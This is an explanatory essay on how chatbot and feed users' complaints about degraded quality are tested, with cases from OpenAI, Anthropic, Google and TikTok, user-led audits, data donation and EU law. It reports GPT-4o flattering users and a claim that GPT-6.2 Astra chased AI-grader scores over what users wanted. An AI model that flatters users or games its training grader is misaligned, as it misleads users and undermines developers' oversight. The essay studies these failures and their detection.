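Some users collected their own evidence. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls by Claude. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The files are much better evidence than an impression because they recorded what Claude did at the time. But differences between earlier and later sessions can also result from changes in the tasks. The change to how the tool displayed its reasoning might also have affected her measure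 of depth. InfoQ notes that the symptoms she reported closely matched Anthropic's three causes, although the company's account doesn't confirm all of her claims.

The argument over reasoning effort also shows how hard it is to infer preferences from behaviour. After the first complaints, Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, and most users stayed on medium, the default. This was weak evidence that they preferred it, because people often leave a default alone without thinking about it. Users kept telling the company that they would rather have high effort by default and choose less for simple tasks, and Anthropic believed them. However, the people who complained may not have had the same preferences as other users, some of whom may have liked the shorter waits.

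The quality of Claude's answers fell in both cases, but nothing suggests that training had rewarded the wrong behaviour. Anthropic fixed the problems by repairing servers, code and settings, whereas OpenAI had to bring back a differently trained model to fix GPT-4o fully. The decision about reasoning effort comes closest to a dispute about aims, since it involved a trade-off between speed and intelligence, but it was a single choice that Anthropic reversed when users objected. The wording of a complaint wouldn't have revealed whether training was the cause, because users could say "it's got worse" whether a server was broken or training had rewarded the wrong behaviour.

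### Complaints about silent switching

Another common theory is that the company secretly swaps the model a user has chosen for another. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-4o complained that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Within days Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

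The users were right about the symptom and the mechanism. OpenAI said its reason was safety, but a user who suspected a plan to save money or retire GPT-4o had no way to check. The previous month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had attributed similar complaints about the new GPT-5 to a simpler cause. He said the program that chose a model for each request had broken down for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

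InfoQ reported a related complaint from 2026. Claude Code users on Reddit found that the tool passed parts of its work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. They could see this only by turning on detailed logs, and Anthropic's explanation of the three changes didn't mention it. One user pointed out that a drop in quality is obvious in conversation but may go unnoticed in an automated process until several tasks later.

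### The complaints of autumn 2026

A few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, early praise gave way to complaints that the model had become less intelligent. 快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, says that Chinese-speaking users complained most, and that many believed OpenAI was passing their requests to weaker models. The site itself blames a shortage of computing power, but quotes no explanation from OpenAI. It reports that OpenAI started to fix the problem with an app update on 15 September, and that some users found the update helped a little.

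The site also observed that such complaints follow almost every new release. If so, they are weak evidence about any particular release. People may try easy tasks first and harder ones later, or get used to abilities that impressed them at first.

Users did have a test that could support the switching theory. A web page gave them three random challenges to put to Astra, and they pasted the answers back for analysis. The test relies on language models picking some numbers more often than others when asked for a random one, with frequencies that differ between models. In an invented example, the strong model answers "7" 80% of the time and the weak one 30%. The chance of getting no 7 in three answers would then be 0.2³, or 0.8%, with the strong model and 0.7³, or 34%, with the weak one, so this result would favour the weak model by a factor of about 43. If the strong model answered "7" only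 40% of the time, the factor would fall to 1.6, and three answers would be very weak evidence.

The page's value therefore depends on how distinctive the models' habits are and how carefully its makers measured them. A new system prompt could also change the answers even if the model stayed the same. And the test might well miss a change like Anthropic's in March, when the company kept the same model but let it reason for less time.

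The evidence about Google's Gemini is weaker. After Reddit users claimed that it was getting "dumber", Android Authority asked its readers whether Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reports more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said yes, just under 20% said no, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it. Readers chose whether to vote, and those with a grievance had more reason to. The question was also leading. Walker gives no test results and no response from Google.

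The readers' comments are more informative than the total, because they describe at least two different complaints. One reader estimated that the answers were about a fifth as comprehensive as before and blamed a cut in computing power. Old conversations could show whether the answers had become shorter, but not why. Another reader preferred Claude and said that Gemini had last been good and competitive in December 2025. A chatbot that hasn't changed can seem worse to someone who has started using a better one.

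In November 2026, users complained about more than the quality of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described mostly negative user feedback. The model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought it was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would score highly, even when the user wanted something else.

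If he is right, the training objective is at fault, as it was with GPT-4o. The theory is plausible because companies use AI systems to grade answers during training. Altman partly acknowledged the problem when he announced the model, writing that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". But he didn't mention graders, and a model could also misread its users because it had seen too few ordinary requests in training. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to train the model with a different grader and check whether it followed users' intentions better.

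### How the complaints score

Companies confirmed the symptom in all four cases from before autumn 2026. This doesn't mean most complaints are justified, since a company has more reason to publish an explanation when it has found something. The delay in the table runs from the start of the fault to the first fix, except for model switching, where it runs from the complaints to the company's answer.

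| Complaint | Symptom confirmed? | Cause confirmed? | Delay | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters people (April 2025) | Yes | Partly: OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including training on ratings | 3 days | User feedback and internal signals, then OpenAI's review |
| Claude has got worse (August 2025) | Yes | Yes, three bugs, according to Anthropic | About a month for the first bug | Detailed user reports and an engineering investigation |
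| ChatGPT switches models (September 2025) | Yes | Yes, a system for sensitive conversations | Days | A statement by OpenAI |
| Claude Code has got worse (March 2026) | Yes | Yes: a deliberate cut in effort, a bug and a harmful instruction | 34, 15 and 4 days | User reports, code inspection and broader evaluations |
| GPT-6 Astra has got worse (September 2026) | Partly: some users said an update helped | No | Days | Unsettled |
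| Gemini has got worse (November 2026) | No | No | None to measure | Unsettled: the evidence is a reader poll |
| GPT-6.2 Astra misreads its users (November 2026) | Partly: Altman said the models should be nicer to work with | No | None to measure | Unsettled |

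## Turning reports into usable oversight

### From a complaint to a finding

The complaint about Gemini will be hard to settle, because a reader poll doesn't include the answers that annoyed people, the dates of those answers or anything to compare them with. Someone who collects all three can often turn a complaint into a finding.

| Step | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Record the symptom apart from the attributed cause | Users can be right about what happened and wrong about why. |
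| Attach the output, date, version and settings | People misremember, and two users may have different systems. |
| Sample users who didn't complain | Complainers aren't typical, and some faults please people. |
| Group cases by segment and date | A fault in one group can disappear in the total. |
| Reproduce the symptom | One bad output may be chance. |
| Compare with a control | Something else may have changed at the same time. |
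| Decide what to do | The number of complaints doesn't show how serious the fault is. |

Suppose users write that a chatbot's makers have "made it lazy to save money". When the company asks what happened, several say they asked for ten recipes and got four. Getting four recipes instead of ten is the symptom, and the wish to save money is the users' theory of its cause. The company should keep the theory, which may suggest something to test, but count only the symptom.

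Each report also needs the request, the answer and some idea of what the user wanted. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's everyday chatbot conversations together with each user's purpose and judgment of the outcome. The text alone wouldn't show whether an answer with four recipes was adequate, since four may be plenty for someone choosing tonight's dinner but useless to someone compiling a cookbook.

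The company then draws 400 requests for long lists at random from each of four groups, whether or not the user complained.

| Group | Lists cut short |
|---|---|
| Old version, computer | 8 (2%) |
| Old version, phone | 8 (2%) |
| New version, computer | 10 (2.5%) |
| New version, phone | 48 (12%) |

The problem is concentrated among phone users with the new version, even if computer users who had read the same viral post complained just as much. To reproduce it, the company sends the same 200 requests to both phone versions and gets short lists 4 times from the old one and 24 times from the new one. It needs this many requests because the same request can produce ten recipes on Monday and four on Tuesday. It then gives the new version the old phone instructions and changes nothing else. If the count falls back to about 4, the new instructions caused the short lists. The reason someone wrote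 the new instructions is probably in the company's records.

Feeds are harder to test because every account has its own history, so Kaplan and colleagues used copied accounts on TikTok. They checked that the feed treated the copies alike, and they ran the copies at the same time so that a change at TikTok or a sudden shortage of cooking videos would affect them equally. But *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* points out that automated accounts lack the authenticity and variety of real users.

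Control groups can harm people when the change under test is a safety measure. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, reported by Bloomberg, about a safety change that TikTok kept from 10% of its US users to measure engagement. The group contained about 15 million people, including a teenager who died. This doesn't establish that the change would have prevented the death, but it raises the question of why the group was so large. The margin of error of a percentage shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 users are enough to measure a 50% share to within about one percentage point. Measuring rare harms requires larger groups, but a company can still set an end date and stop early if the protected group is clearly doing better.

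### What users find that experts miss

Users sometimes carry out much of this process themselves. Twitter users suspected that the site's photo-cropping program favoured white faces over Black ones, so they posted test images, compared results and looked for counterexamples. Researchers have called this "everyday algorithm auditing", a form of user-led audit, in which ordinary users start or carry out a test of a system for harmful behaviour. Twitter's own analysis in 2021 found a bias in the same direction, and the company largely gave up automatic cropping. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that several such audits have led large companies to change or drop an algorithm. Successful audits attract the most attention, though, so these cases can't show how often users' suspicions are right.

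DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how people look for harmful algorithmic behaviour. They watched 23 people search Google Images, had them keep a diary for 14 days, and brought some of them together in workshops to assess the reports. Participants submitted 160 reports, 74 from their ordinary use of apps and websites and 86 from deliberate searching. Of the 160, 84 gave some indication that an algorithm was involved, 126 explained why the behaviour seemed harmful, and only 77, just under half, did both. The researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they weren't sure about, so the other 83 shouldn't be counted as errors, but a company that invites reports should expect to do a lot of sorting.

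People's own experience guided where they looked. A plus-size participant noticed how few body types appeared in pictures of a "group of people". Others pointed out that the wedding photos included no disabled people, which the researchers hadn't anticipated when they chose the task. Experience could also keep people from noticing a problem. One participant thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone in results for the same search. Nobody who volunteered described themselves as very conservative, and such a person might have noticed other things.

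Workshop participants found reports hard to interpret without context. One group examined a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos about male game developers. They wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the user had been in private browsing mode. Another group couldn't tell whether pictures of earrings came from a search or an advert. Participants asked good questions about each other's reports, but nobody could answer them afterwards if the original user hadn't recorded the details.

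A tool can help one person test a system on a much larger scale. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool for auditing Perspective API, which publishers use to score how toxic comments are. As Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) explains, the user first rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Using ratings from people with similar judgments, the tool then takes about 30 seconds to train a model that predicts how this user would rate thousands of other comments. The user picks a topic, sees where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted ratings, and selects examples for a report. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

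Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. They found problems that expert audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate and was too quick to flag slurs that marginalized communities have reclaimed. But the differences the tool shows depend on predicted ratings, so some may be the tool's mistakes, and users need to read the examples before reporting them. Participants also disagreed about an insult for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected only when someone used it to attack a person, and others objected to any use. More testing can't settle this disagreement because it is about what the program should do.

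Lam thinks the method could work for feeds. It would be harder there because a feed's score for a post depends on who is reading, unlike Perspective's score for a comment.

Newer tools are meant to connect users with the people who can fix a system. Researchers designed the WeAudit platform with both groups. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) adds AI agents that help a person audit a chatbot. One agent suggests prompts, another points out possible failures, and a third drafts the report. A fourth combines the findings of many users for the company's staff. This could save a lot of sorting, but user audits are valuable because people think of things that experts and their software don't. If the first agent proposes most of the prompts, users may mainly test what it would have tested anyway. A company could check this by giving half of the users no suggestions and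 comparing what the two halves find.

### Why companies leave reports unused

Even good reports often lead to no action. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) interviewed 12 people at nine companies who had tried to involve users in testing AI products. The interviewees valued what users told them. Five had quoted users directly to persuade colleagues that a problem was real, and one said bad experiences motivated business owners far better than graphs did.

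But all 12 said they needed clear numbers to get findings accepted. One of them was asked what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad and could offer only a complicated story. A product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive". Staff also had no good way to combine thousands of written reports. Companies that pay people to label data usually go with the majority, which can discard the report that matters. One interviewee imagined a sample that nobody found offensive except "auditor number 39".

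Suppose 40 randomly chosen users check an output that would offend only members of a group that makes up 2% of users. On average, 0.8 of the 40 would belong to that group, so the company should expect only about one objection even if the problem is real. The chance that the sample includes nobody from the group is 45% (0.98⁴⁰). Asking 40 members of the group would be far more informative, but interviewees often didn't know which groups to ask or how to reach them, and privacy rules limited what they could find out about the people they did recruit.

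Other obstacles had little to do with the quality of the evidence. Six interviewees mentioned bad publicity, and one described users who had looked for the worst possible output and posted it on social media without telling the company. Eight said that companies prioritize some users' reports over others'. A complaint from a famous research institute would come before the same complaint from a community college. One interviewee described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study of a marginalized group, but none existed because nobody had studied the group.

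These interviews predate the mass use of chatbots. The interviewees were also enthusiasts, so the average company may have been less receptive. The paper suggests dealing with the fear of publicity by borrowing a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw often report it privately and publish it if the company hasn't fixed it by a deadline. This would give companies time to investigate and leave users with some leverage.

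### Data donation

Outsiders can avoid some of these obstacles by getting the records from users. In data donation, people download the file a platform holds on them and share it with researchers. In the European Union, they can demand this file under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

*Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?*, a French study published in November 2026, illustrates what the files add. After that autumn's protests, it analysed 964,000 public videos with 16 billion views in total. Videos showing violence accounted for 14% of the views, less than videos about the protesters' demands or videos with humour. Violence could have made up 14% of what everyone watched, or one viewer in seven could have watched almost nothing else. These two possibilities would have very different consequences, and public view counts can't distinguish them, so the researchers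 asked people to donate their watch histories.

A donated TikTok history lists which videos an account played and when. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) used these files to estimate how long people watched most videos. If one video started at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the person watched the first for at most 12 seconds. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) surveyed 1,590 TikTok users, classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted, and invited all of them to donate their data. Researchers can compare what the people who donate say about their use with what they did.

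A group of newsrooms and research institutes has already used this method to study politics on TikTok. Before the German election of February 2025, 681 users donated their histories to the group. Stuttgarter Zeitung reported that parties posted 1.2% of the videos in the average feed and political influencers at least 1.3%, or together about five of every 200 videos. This is evidence against the idea that politicians dominated TikTok during the campaign, although the analysis covered only the most popular influencers.

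The donors were mostly well-educated women in their twenties, and few lived in eastern Germany, so the figures may not hold for other users. According to DIZH, a Zurich research programme, donors received an analysis of their own feed, which probably appealed most to people already curious about their feeds.

Researchers could also use donated data to test folk theories. Several of the TikTok users Vera and Ghosh interviewed believed that a single search had filled their feeds with unwanted videos. With a few hundred histories that include searches, researchers could count the videos on a topic before and after each person's first search for it. They would need to check whether the number was already rising before the search, since a person may search for something because the feed has started showing it. Even then, the histories would show only what TikTok displayed and when. Experiments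 with copied accounts could establish whether the search was the cause.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the strictest general rules. It requires platforms to state in their terms which main criteria their recommender systems use, why some matter more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling.

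The rules on complaints are narrow. A platform generally has to give users its reasons when it removes or demotes their posts for breaking the law or its rules, and unless it is small, it must also let them appeal. This should help people who suspect a shadowban. But someone whose feed has filled with arguments has no comparable right to an investigation, because the platform hasn't made a moderation decision about them.

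That problem falls under a separate duty. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommender systems, and take steps to reduce them. They must also give researchers access to public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study such risks. In principle, those researchers could request the A/B test results that outsiders need to judge whether a feed has the wrong objective.

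The European Commission has started to enforce these rules. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram didn't let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals, which a company would need to check a report. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how features such as endless scrolling and its personalized recommender system could harm users. Companies can contest preliminary findings, which are not rulings.

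The DSA's drafters had platforms and search engines in mind, and its rules on recommender systems don't cover how a chatbot composes a reply. Chatbot makers therefore have no equivalent general duty to explain what a chatbot's training rewarded.

Some US states have passed disclosure laws. Minnesota's 2024 law on social media manipulation requires platforms, from July 2025, to explain how they assess users' views of the quality of content and how they use those assessments in ranking. Such laws can conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number gives some information about users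 in distress, but it doesn't measure whether the chatbot made them feel better or worse.

### Whether reports should be able to block a launch

None of these laws specifies how much weight a company must give a complaint. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative signals block a launch even when the measurements look good. The best argument for this policy is that the measurements may share a flaw with the training, as they did with that update, whereas testers judge by a different standard.

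A pause is also often cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. Let p be the probability of a serious fault, d the chance that an investigation would find it, H the harm avoided and C the cost of the delay. Pausing is worthwhile if:

pdH > C

Suppose that a serious fault would do 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, and that an investigation would find half of all serious faults. The company should then pause whenever the probability of a serious fault is above 10%. If one release in 20 normally has a serious fault, and testers are three times as likely to express unease about a faulty release as about a sound one, their unease raises the probability from 5% to about 14%. That would justify a pause even though the release probably has no serious fault.

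One argument against letting user complaints block a release is that complaints may follow almost every release, whether or not anything is wrong. A company that stopped for all of them would then release very little, and users would wait longer for improvements, including safety fixes. Organized groups could also use the power to block for their own purposes. For example, the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o might have used it to stop the model's replacement. Some users sincerely prefer the more harmful version, so their complaints would push the company in the wrong direction. Investigating properly also means reading conversations, including those of people who never complained and may not want anyone to read them.

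These objections apply much more to the public than to testers. A company chooses its testers, can ask them follow-up questions and can get their consent to read everything they write. Testers also report before a launch, while most public complaints come afterwards, when the decision is whether to withdraw a version. It therefore makes sense to let a few testers trigger a short pause over a vague worry, but to ask for more from the public, such as saved outputs that the company can reproduce. A large campaign without such outputs would then have less influence than three people with good examples.

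The company would also have to decide in advance who can order the pause and what evidence would end it. Otherwise the decision is likely to fall to the business teams that, according to the industry interviews, sometimes ignored reports from people outside their target audience. If users enjoy the suspected fault or can't see it, the company needs to test for it directly instead of relying on complaints, for example by checking whether a chatbot tells both sides of the same dispute that they are right.
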